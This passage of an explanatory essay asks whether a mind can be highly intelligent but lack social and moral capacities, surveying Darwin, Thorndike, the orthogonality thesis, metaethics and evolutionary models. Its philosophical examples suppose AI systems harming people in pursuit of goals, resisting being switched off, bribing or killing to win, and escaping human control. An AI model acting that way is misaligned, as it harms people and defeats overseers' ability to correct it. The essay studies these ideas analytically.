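# Can a mind be highly intelligent but weak in social and moral capacities?

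## How intelligence, social ability and moral concern differ

Philosophers, psychologists, evolutionary biologists and, increasingly, artificial intelligence researchers study whether a mind can be highly intelligent but weak in social and moral capacities. Clear cases are scarce because every highly intelligent mind that people know well either evolved in a social animal or, like the language models behind today's chatbots, learned from text written by people. These minds usually have some understanding of other people and often some concern for them, but high intelligence might be possible without either.

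Suppose an artificial scientist in a chemistry laboratory designs better experiments than anyone on the staff but cannot tell what its colleagues believe. While a chemist is at lunch, it moves a toxic reagent into the rack where she keeps her buffer solution. It doesn't warn her because it has no idea that she will still think the rack is safe. A second system, just as good at chemistry, does the same thing. It knows what she will think, but doesn't warn her because stopping to explain would delay the afternoon's run. The chemist is in the same danger both times. Telling the first system that she doesn't know about the reagent might fix the problem immediately, but it wouldn't help with the second, which already knows.

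People might say of both systems that their social or moral faculties are weak. The phrase covers four different deficits, one for each of these capacities:

- *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The first scientist lacks it.
- *Social motivation* is wanting company, approval or good standing with others for its own sake. A scientist without it might warn the chemist and have no interest in her thanks.
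- *Moral knowledge* is knowing what counts as right or wrong, and being able to predict how people will judge an act. A scientist without it might publish her result under its own name and not foresee the row.
- *Moral concern* is present when the interests of others, or moral norms, move someone to act. The second scientist lacks it.

The first scientist might care deeply about the chemist and still poison her, while the second could pass an exam in research ethics. Social motivation is probably the easiest to confuse with moral concern, because people often behave decently when they want approval. But a scientist that craved approval might also hide a mistake to avoid losing it.

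*General intelligence* is the ability to solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems, whatever goal the solutions serve. Because the goal doesn't matter, this definition leaves out morality. Social skill is harder to leave out, since working out what a colleague believes is itself a problem to solve. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) similarly define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. They argue that nobody can reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices about how much each goal and environment counts. They expect AI to be "strange", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with occasional errors that few humans would make. On that account, the first scientist may be outstandingly intelligent despite the gap in its abilities. Someone who insists that a general intelligence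 must do everything people do can deny that the scientist is one, but only by stipulating what the term means.

### Darwin's conscience and Thorndike's foreman

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect came near the human level. Social instincts give an animal pleasure in company, some sympathy with its fellows and a readiness to help them. These instincts are always present, whereas hunger or the wish for revenge soon passes. An intelligent animal keeps recalling what it has done, so when it has followed a brief desire against its social instincts, it later feels dissatisfied and resolves to act differently. Darwin took this to be conscience. He gave the example of swallows, which desert late nestlings when the urge to migrate takes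 hold. He thought a swallow with a human memory would feel remorse at the end of its journey. Language then allows the community's opinion to guide conduct, and habit strengthens obedience to that opinion.

On this account, a conscience requires social instincts as well as intellect. Darwin considered a man who has no sympathy and whose bad desires outweigh his social instincts, and concluded that only fear of punishment and long-run self-interest would hold him back. The second scientist closely resembles this man. Darwin also thought that a conscience could favour very different things from ours. If people grew up under the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The theory therefore predicts that any intelligent social animal will have some moral concern, but not what that concern will favour. It doesn't predict moral concern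 in an intelligent animal without social instincts.

The philosopher Vincent di Norcia argues in *Darwin On Moral Intelligence* (2009) that Darwin said too little about theory of mind. The mental powers Darwin lists are mostly reflective, such as memory and foresight, and di Norcia objects that moral life also takes social skills: reading body language, imagining another's position and negotiating. The objection seems fair, although Darwin's appeal to public opinion already assumes an animal that can tell what its neighbours think of it.

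In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) divided intelligence into three kinds. Abstract intelligence is the ability to handle ideas and symbols, mechanical intelligence is the ability to handle things such as a lathe or a boat, and social intelligence is the ability to understand and manage people. He observed that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. Thorndike thought that a person notably good in one kind is usually above average in others, but that the correlation is far from perfect.

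Social intelligence in Thorndike's sense is a skill, and a person can have it without being kind. Thorndike remarked that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. A good swindler also needs all six of the social competencies that *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) lists: perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning, creativity and interaction.

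Thorndike also saw that social intelligence is hard to test. An examiner can show a child photographs and ask which lady is worried, but Thorndike doubted that pictures could replace real people, whose faces and voices change in response to what one does. He counted general reasoning about people, such as in history or sociology, as abstract intelligence. A mind could therefore write a good social psychology textbook and still deal very badly with people in a meeting, and a written test might not reveal the difference.

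### Dissociations and what they prove

The mechanic who fails as a foreman is an example of a *dissociation*, a case in which one capacity is missing or impaired while another is intact. On its own, the case is weak evidence that the two capacities differ. Running a crew may simply be harder than running a lathe, and the mechanic may have only enough of a single general ability for the easier job. The reverse case, a good foreman who cannot mend a lathe, rules out that explanation, and the two cases together form a *double dissociation*. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) describes the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

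*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023) gives a short proof of this reasoning. Suppose that a single ability $p$ determines both a score in mechanics, $C = f(p)$, and a score in managing people, $D = g(p)$, and that neither score falls when $p$ rises. If the foreman scores lower than the mechanic on $C$ but higher on $D$, he must have both less $p$ and more $p$ than the mechanic, which is impossible. Therefore, no single ability of this kind explains the two scores.

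That rules out one shared quantity, but it does not show that the mind consists of separate parts, and neuropsychologists have long argued over how much more can be inferred. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) points out that double dissociations can emerge in connectionist networks, which are simulated networks of simple linked units, even when they have no separate component for each function. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* (2020) reports the more general objection that one can construct dissociations without separate processes, and vice versa. In practice, a local injury also tends to produce a whole syndrome rather than a single symptom, as Damasceno notes in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (2010). Differences in age, education or the size of the injury can also distort a comparison between patients.

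Much of this dispute has limited bearing on whether a combination of traits can exist, because one brilliant person who cannot read other people shows that the combination occurs, however the brain produces it. How the person came to lack the capacity matters more. An adult who loses a social capacity through injury had it while growing up, so the case shows that intelligence can survive the loss but leaves open whether the same intelligence could have developed without that capacity.

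Researchers can deliberately damage an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In an *ablation*, they disable chosen parts of the network and see which abilities suffer. Unlike neurologists, they can control the location and size of the damage. But the point about history still applies, because the network did its learning before it was damaged.

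### Five reasons why a combination might be missing

A *constraint* is anything that makes a combination of traits impossible, resource-intensive or unlikely to arise by a given process. These are three very different kinds of obstacle.

Some combinations of mental strengths and weaknesses are logically impossible. Lying means trying to make someone believe something you think is false, so no mind could deliberately lie without some grasp of what others believe, whatever it is made of and however it was raised. Philosophers dispute whether a logical constraint also ties moral concern to intelligence. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so there is no such constraint.

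Social and scientific reasoning may depend on the same mechanism. Mathur and colleagues describe theory of mind as counterfactual reasoning about social situations, or working out what would happen if things were different. A chemist also reasons counterfactually when she asks what the result would have been at a lower temperature. If one mechanism serves both purposes, a designer who removes it to eliminate the social skill will also impair the ability to reason about chemistry.

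Traits can also depend on each other during development, even if they rely on different mechanisms in adults. A child learns language, and with it most of arithmetic and history, from other people. A child who took no interest in faces or voices might therefore fall behind even in subjects that have nothing to do with people, which would be a developmental constraint.

Selection is a separate matter, since an animal that functions well may still leave few descendants. Darwin supposed that in species that benefit from living in groups, the individuals that cared least for their comrades would die in greater numbers. The social brain hypothesis holds that large brains evolved mainly to meet the demands of group living. This suggests another selective constraint, because selection would do little to favour large brains without groups.

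The last kind, constraint by training material, applies most plainly to machines. *Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the correct prediction more likely. Much of that text is about people acting on their beliefs. A model can continue a detective story better if it tracks which characters know about the will, so training on such text encourages theory of mind. It also encourages moral knowledge, because people write so much about who behaved badly. It is much less obvious that predicting such text produces social motivation or moral concern.

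Other training methods need no such text. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (2023) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, starting with random moves and playing against itself, without studying any human games. Its training gave it no opportunity to learn what people believe. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models after pretraining, so both methods can shape a single system.

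Shared machinery, joint development, selection and training material could each make clever, unsociable minds rare, but each is specific to a particular way of making minds. Darwin repeats an example of selection from the explorer Francis Galton. The half-wild cattle of southern Africa could hardly bear to leave the herd even for a moment. A few grazed apart, but lions watched for stragglers and kept such animals rare. The men who broke in cattle for harness also watched for these animals, because they made the best lead oxen. Once people took charge of the herd, the type was viable and even valuable.

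An ox that grazes alone is weak evidence that a scientist could lack a conscience. Even if high intelligence is possible in principle without social and moral capacities, such a mind might be very hard to produce in practice. The rarity of such minds is some evidence of that difficulty, but it is weaker evidence because the known cases, human minds and the models trained on human writing, share so much of their history.

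### A map of the empty places

Biologists use a *morphospace* to think about combinations of traits that no known creature has. Each axis is a trait, and each known creature is a point. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (2022) traces the method to work on the shapes of shells and adds that an empty region can be evidence of a constraint or of a path evolution could not take.

*The Morphospace of Consciousness*, which first circulated in 2017, applies the method to minds. Its computational axis covers integrating information across tasks, and its autonomous axis covers acting on one's own in an environment, including the reflexes that keep an organism alive. The social axis measures the information that a population generates by interacting, beyond what its members would generate separately, so the score describes the society an individual lives in more than the individual. Humans score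 highest on all three axes because the map uses them as its benchmark. The AI systems of the time (IBM's Watson, AlphaGo, Siri) score high on computation but low on autonomy and sociality, while synthetic life forms such as protocells have some autonomy but score low on the other two axes.

Much of the cube is therefore empty. One empty corner is for future machines that are good at computation and have complex social interactions but little autonomy. Another is for autonomous, social systems with modest computational ability. The corner most relevant to this report is for agents that are highly autonomous and good at computation but lack social drives. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* says only briefly that evolution would disfavour such agents. Its wider argument is that cooperation makes groups more resilient to predators and other dangers, and that an animal in a crowd cannot learn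 every neighbour's habits individually and does better to infer what each intends. This is a plausible constraint on what evolution would select, but it gives no reason to think such agents couldn't be engineered. The positions on the map are also rough judgements, so the distances between them are not measurements.

The placement of AI is also out of date, since it rests on game-playing programs and voice assistants from before the spread of language models. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) offers newer maps. On its map of nervous systems and machines, artificial agents still cluster at low agency and mostly at low social interaction, partly because people set their objectives and can copy, pause or restart them without loss. Insect societies, by contrast, combine dense interaction with little individual cognition. On a separate map of pairings between humans and machines,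 the region of rich, sophisticated exchange was largely empty until language models filled it. Solé and colleagues attribute such gaps to evolutionary accident, physical limits and the habits of designers, and they state outright that the gaps among brainless organisms do not indicate impossible forms of cognition.

None of these maps has an axis for moral concern, so the scientist that let the chemist reach for the rack would be at the same point as one that stopped her.

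## Philosophical arguments about whether intelligence brings morality with it

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A brilliant machine might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximizer has become the standard example in this debate because it would take people apart for materials if that yielded more paperclips.

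The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions, but these have nothing to do with morality. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

### Hume's argument and his knave

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot make anyone act. A chemist who believes that a reagent is toxic will keep away from it if she wants to stay healthy, but a poisoner with the same belief will pick it up. Bostrom draws on this view to support his thesis, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

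1. Greater intelligence gives an agent truer beliefs and better plans.
2. Beliefs and plans move an agent only if they serve some desire that it already has.
3. Beliefs about what is morally right are no exception.
4. Therefore, an agent can become more and more intelligent without ever coming to want what is right.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Bostrom doesn't want to depend on it, so he gives three ways the thesis could still hold if some beliefs motivate by themselves. The agent might have another desire strong enough to override them. It might be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs. Or it might be built so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. The overriding desire is the most convincing, since nearly everyone has known what they ought to do and done something else. It is harder to see why a mind that knows almost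 everything would be ignorant about morality.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but cheats when he can profit without damaging the society he depends on. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument for honesty that satisfied such a man. The knave will lack the peace of mind that comes with integrity, but that loss troubles only people who already dislike cheating. Hume added that knaves tend to overreach and get caught. That risk gives people a practical reason to be honest, but it is a much weaker reason for a mind that rarely miscalculates.

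Later moral philosophers discuss a purer case, the *amoralist*, who sincerely seems to agree that cheating is wrong and can explain why, but has no motivation to avoid it. An ethics professor who takes bribes without guilt might be an amoralist. In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams argued that a man who cares about even one friend is not so far from moral concern, because he already knows how to act for someone else's sake. A thorough amoralist would have to lack even that concern for a friend. Philosophers often cite psychopaths as real examples, but whether they fit the description is a clinical question.

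### Can reason alone commit an agent to morality?

Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational agent would act only on principles that it could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a false promise relies on a trust that would disappear if everyone in difficulty did the same, so he is making an exception of himself that he cannot justify. Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to reach a similar conclusion from the bare fact of being an agent:

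1. Every agent acts for purposes that it considers worth pursuing.
2. It needs freedom and basic well-being to pursue any purpose at all, so it must regard them as necessary goods.
3. It must therefore hold that others ought not to take them away.
4. Its only ground for saying so is that it is an agent, and others are agents too.
5. To be consistent, it must accept that it ought not to take away theirs.

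If Gewirth's argument worked, a paperclip maximizer that trampled on people would be making a logical error, and greater intelligence should help it find the error. The problem is the third step. The maximizer needs electricity and will try to stop people from cutting it off, but it doesn't need to think that they *ought* to leave it on. It can treat them as an obstacle, like bad weather. Gewirth also needs more than consistency. A chess player who has reason to win must admit that her opponent has the same reason, but she can still try to beat him.

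A Kantian might still be right that the maximizer is irrational in some broader sense. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still plan superbly. To challenge the orthogonality thesis, a Kantian would have to show that a lack of moral concern makes an agent worse at prediction or planning, and Gewirth doesn't attempt this in his argument.

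### Moral facts that move whoever knows them

Another argument starts from *moral realism*, the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Realism alone isn't enough, since a machine might discover the moral facts and ignore them. The missing link is *motivational internalism*. As *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it, there is a necessary connection between sincerely judging an act to be wrong and having at least some minimal motivation not to do it. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what the argument requires:

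1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any such agent that knows what morality requires will act on it.
4. Therefore, any sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally.

Häggström calls the combination a "tall order", although he doesn't rule it out. *Against Coercion* (2026) relies on something close to it to argue that, if realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. It also notes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. That weakens the prediction, because an AI might know a moral law perfectly well and still break it.

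Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. About 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, accepted or leaned towards realism. They were split on internalism, with 41% for it and 45% for externalism. The argument needs both realism and internalism, so at most 41% of these specialists could accept it. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the real figure is probably well below 41%.

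Most versions of internalism are also too weak to show that an intelligent mind would act morally. The motivation they guarantee may be minimal, and a stronger one can override it, as when a smoker sincerely thinks he should stop but keeps smoking. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

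Dung grants the strong version of internalism anyway, but replies that it is about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist can accept that the machine kills everyone, but she will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. On her view, it was using "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong.

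A realist could answer that making a genuine moral judgement means grasping a fact, so the machine is missing a fact, which is odd for a superintelligence. But it is unclear what the machine would do worse without that fact. It can already predict who will suffer, what the neighbours will condemn and how a court will rule. If its plans are no worse, the missing insight is not part of intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and he explicitly allows that fully understanding moral facts might take a separate faculty. Dung's reply stands unless a realist can give an example of a task, preferably one with no moral content, that a mind unmoved by morality would fail.

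Humans might not survive even if there were a true morality and a machine acted on it. Häggström cites a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A machine following it would convert as much matter as possible, including human brains, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is best known as a premise in an argument that AI poses an *existential risk*, meaning that it could wipe out humanity. The other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. On their view, a machine that escapes human control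 would need general intelligence that exceeds ours in virtually every domain, but the thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They argue that a generally intelligent agent could also reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to those who fear such machines, it could work out that it might win by bribing its opponent, that it could rob a bank to pay the bribe, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it would apparently never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary, which is a good objection to anyone who thinks the program *couldn't* consider that other things matter more.

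Häggström replies that the program could consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. He adds that an intelligent mind also avoids accepting false claims, and the claim that keeping the promise is better is false if "better" means "wins more games of Go". This answer assumes that "better" has no objective meaning for the program to discover, as Häggström acknowledges when he discusses moral realism.

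A simpler answer to Müller and Cannon is to separate facts from preferences. Their list of supposedly inaccessible thoughts includes the thought that stabbing the human hurts them and should therefore be avoided. The first half is an ordinary fact, which a program would need to know to scheme well against people. The second half expresses a preference, which planning well does not require. Dung makes the same distinction when he says that a superintelligence might give the best answers in the world to questions about what it ought to do and not care about any of them.

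Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep redefining the problem as the battle changes. The comparison shows that high-level planning involves reflecting on goals. But the general gives up a battle in order to win the war, and her reflection never changes that final goal. A paperclip maximizer could likewise revise its intermediate goals while still aiming to make as many paperclips as possible.

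### Would a clever mind keep a bad goal?

People sometimes change what they fundamentally care about, so defenders of the thesis need to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't. Häggström asks the reader to imagine a paperclip maximizer wondering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

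The exceptions, in which an agent has reason to change its final goal, mostly involve bargains and threats. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI orders the paperclip maximizer to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. It offers $10^{17}$ paperclips for obeying and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximizer calculates that obeying will produce more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Bostrom describes a milder case, in which others can read an agent's goals and won't deal with it unless they trust it. The agent might then make keeping its promises a final goal. Hume's knave profits only because nobody can see his policy. If others could read his mind, he might do best to become honest, but he would have no such reason to start caring about anyone who had nothing to offer him.

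Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the claim that rational agents tend to protect their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants and is at no point instrumentally irrational. If they are right, a paperclip maximizer could give up its goal without making a mistake. This gives little support to the view that intelligence brings morality, because the maximizer could just as well adopt another goal that has nothing to do with morality.

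A more serious problem is that the defence is partly circular. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximizer couldn't come to see that ecosystems are worth more than office supplies. Häggström answered that, if it did, paperclips had never really been its final goal. He later conceded that this answer assumes the kind of stable final goals that are in dispute. Dung's defence has a similar weakness. It depends on the claim that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to a goal the system already has, which is again Hume's view. A critic of Dung therefore has to show that reasoning can produce a new final desire in a mind that has no existing desire from which it could develop.

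Human moral progress looks like an example of people changing their goals through reflection. Dung suggests that the human equivalent of a machine's final goals may instead be basic drives such as hunger, which people don't reason themselves out of. Hunger strikers do override theirs, but for the sake of something else they care about. If Darwin was right that social instincts underlie conscience, then people who reflect on their goals and become kinder had some sympathy to start with. Reflection could improve them without improving a mind whose original goal was to make paperclips. This is speculative, but it would explain why both sides find their own view so obvious.

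### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

The thesis is about final goals, so it allows a highly intelligent mind to lack moral concern and social motivation. Theory of mind and moral knowledge are abilities, and the arguments for the thesis give no reason to think that a mind could lose them and stay equally intelligent. If anything, the usual stories assume that it could not. For example, a Go program cannot bribe its opponent unless it understands that she wants money. Müller and Cannon suspect that superhuman planning would require an understanding of agents and their intentions, and Dung readily accepts that superintelligence might entail excellent moral reasoning. These arguments support the possibility of the laboratory scientist that knows the chemist will reach for the rack and doesn't care, but not the one that cannot tell what she believes.

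The thesis also does not predict which minds people will build. Bostrom says in a footnote that he is claiming only logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. Elsewhere in the paper he goes further, claiming that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values. He wrote that years before language models, which learn at least some moral knowledge from their training text.

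Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis, closer to engineering. He argues first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He then argues that if people can build an AI of human-level intelligence, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. The second claim matters most here, and it is also the most likely to depend on how the AI is built. If minds revise their own goals, the orthogonality thesis implies that they could settle on almost any goal, while the tall order implies that they would all settle on the same one. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there are positions between these extremes, since such minds might settle on one of a limited number of goals.

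The philosopher Peter Railton gives a reason to expect some such limit. As Dung reports it, Railton hypothesizes that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation depend on each other. If so, a designer could not easily remove the second ability without damaging the first. Railton's claim is about what tends to happen, so it is compatible with the thesis. Dung answers that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it. This answer is weaker against Railton than against Müller and Cannon, because Railton could be right about how minds learn even if understanding and caring are logically separate. Dung says that a critic should show that certain final goals are a precondition for learning certain abilities. His evidence against such a precondition comes from reinforcement learning, where designers can train a system to pursue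 almost any reward, including a meaningless one. He leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce competence across a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, maintains that the thesis does not apply to language models at all. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are $10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$ possible 500-word answers, too many for any machine to evaluate one by one, so a mind needs a prior sense of what is relevant. Language models get theirs from human writing, which Heylighen thinks also carries human values. He argues that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step, except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

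Heylighen is surely right that no intelligent agent can consider everything, so the simplest picture of the paperclip maximizer, in which it weighs every possible plan, is unrealistic. But a sense of relevance need not be a moral sense. A skilled con artist also ignores nearly everything irrelevant to the con. Heylighen also assumes that public writing rarely contains criminal plans, which overlooks crime fiction and many court reports. His argument is best understood as a claim that training material constrains what an AI learns, which is fairly plausible for moral knowledge. Critics such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell go further and doubt that "pure" intelligence, free of emotions and bodily needs, exists at all.

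### What people expect of clever machines

Most people seem to expect cleverness and goodness to go together. Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies, fixing their plans before collecting data. They report 3,895 participants, although the nine samples they list add up to 3,913. In the five main studies, British participants read about a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI and rated what they expected him or it to be like.

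In the first of these studies, participants who read that the agent was extremely intelligent expected it to be more moral than did those who read that it had very low intelligence. The description accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.11). In the next study, the agent began with low intelligence, and a breakthrough then made it superhuman. Moral ratings rose for both OmegaAI and Tom, but by about 0.9 points more for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale.

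Myers and Everett defined intelligence for participants much as Bostrom does, as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. "Moral" could have meant only that the agent would understand morality better, so they asked separately about *moral competence*, such as knowing moral norms and predicting good and bad outcomes, and *moral motivation*, such as wanting to help and to avoid harm. These are close to moral knowledge and moral concern.

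| Study | Measure | Competence | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: high or low intelligence, 353 people | partial eta squared, both agents | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 2b: ratings before and after a breakthrough, 362 people | rise for AI, in standard deviations | not given | 1.07 |
| 2b: the same | rise for human, in standard deviations | not given | 0.56 |
| 3: direct question about change, 365 people | expected rise for AI, in standard deviations | 1.25 | 0.92 |
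| 3: the same | expected rise for human, in standard deviations | 1.25 | 0.89 |

Participants did distinguish competence from motivation, since intelligence raised expected competence more. But the effects on expected motivation were still large, and the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect them. Views of danger were less consistent. In the last study, people expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy (by 0.78 standard deviations) and more dangerous (by 0.46), while in study 2b they rated it very slightly less dangerous after the breakthrough.

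One reason for caution is that all five main studies compared high intelligence with very low intelligence. A machine that can barely plan may seem incapable of concern, so some participants may have thought only that concern requires some minimum intelligence, which Bostrom could accept. This objection applies less to two of the pilot studies, where the AI began at about the level of current models and people still expected a breakthrough in its intelligence to make it more moral. But those pilots didn't separate motivation from competence. Participants may also have assumed that whoever built the machine would have made it behave well. Myers and Everett doubt that this explains the results, because Tom had no developer and the breakthrough affected only intelligence.

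The expectation might still be evidence that intelligence brings morality, if people learned it from a real pattern. Dung repeats an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who noted that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most of the leading researchers in Germany and Austria soon left. The example is weaker than it looks, because many of those who left were Jewish or had Jewish spouses, and the law had forced them out of their posts. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis.

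Even if clever people are somewhat kinder on average, whether that tells us anything about machines depends on the cause. If the cause is patient parents and years of schooling, or descent from animals that needed their groups, the finding has no obvious application to a system that had none of these. Language models are an intermediate case, since they had no parents but learned from the writing of people who did. Myers and Everett accept that more capable deployed models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Trusting a model because it is clever may therefore be reasonable for today's products but a serious mistake for the same model without that training.

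Intuitions are most reliable where experience has had a chance to correct them. People spend their lives among other humans, and even among them, dishonest people benefit from being hard to spot. Almost nobody has dealt with a highly intelligent nonhuman mind, so if our intuitions about whether such a mind would be moral are wrong, experience has had little chance to correct them.

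## Models of how evolution links intelligence to social life

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, as Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues report in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022). The share is 3–4% in most mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. In human children it is far higher. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to estimate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At its childhood peak, this use equals 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of all the energy the child needs in a day. Between infancy and puberty, the body grows more slowly at the ages when the brain uses more glucose.

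Other apes don't put brain growth first in this way. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, finds the human pattern puzzling because it keeps people small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. Large brains must have brought some benefit, or at least come along with one. If that benefit was dealing with other members of a group, as the social brain hypothesis holds, evolution would have been unlikely to produce a highly intelligent loner. Such a mind would be less surprising if the benefit was finding food. Biologists can't rerun human evolution to test these explanations, so they build mathematical models of populations and see what evolves under different conditions.

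### Learning alone and learning from others

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, treat the brain as a store of useful knowledge, which could be about finding water, making tools or deceiving a rival. Their model rests on three assumptions:

1. Larger brains cost more, because they need more food, take longer to develop and make birth harder.
2. Larger brains can hold more knowledge.
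3. Knowledge helps an animal to survive or to have more offspring.

An animal can get this knowledge through its own trial and error or from others, which is called *social learning*. The model therefore has three main quantities that evolve together: brain size, the amount of knowledge in the brain, and the probability that an individual learns socially instead of alone.

The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals, all of whom learn alone and have small brains with no knowledge. Each newborn inherits its parent's traits, with occasional mutations, then learns either alone or from its parent. A lone learner acquires, on average, a fixed fraction of what its brain could hold, while a social learner acquires a fixed fraction of what its teacher knows. In a second round of learning, social learners can learn from well-informed adults other than their parent. Some individuals then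 move to another group, after which each individual survives or dies. The risk of death rises with the square of brain size and falls as knowledge accumulates. An individual with no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying if its brain size is 50, and always dies if it is 100. The simulation runs for 200,000 generations, or 5–6 million years at human rates of reproduction.

Populations settled into different regimes depending on the model's settings. Muthukrishna and colleagues report "at least two" regimes, divided at about 50% social learning. When they sort the populations into three groups, the divisions are at about 20% and 66% social learning. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) give each of the three its own hypothesis.

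Most settings led to the asocial regime, in which individuals learn nearly everything on their own. This happens when copying loses too much information or when neighbours know too little to be worth copying. Even populations that began with only social learners soon filled with asocial learners, because at the start nobody knew anything. Most species in this regime keep small brains, but larger brains can evolve if the environment is rich enough for a little knowledge to bring in a lot of food. Basava and colleagues found this prediction consistent with data on octopuses and their relatives.

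In the cultural regime, individuals rely substantially on one another. This requires that they copy accurately relative to how well they could learn alone, and that somebody nearby already knows something worth copying. Larger groups contain more knowledge, which in turn supports larger groups. Brain size and group size are therefore more strongly correlated among the simulated social learners (0.72) than among the lone ones (0.42), although the program does not link the two directly.

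The third regime is cumulative culture, in which a population knows far more than any member could work out. Muthukrishna and colleagues count a population as cumulative if an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of discovering, alone, as much as the average member knows. This regime has the narrowest conditions:

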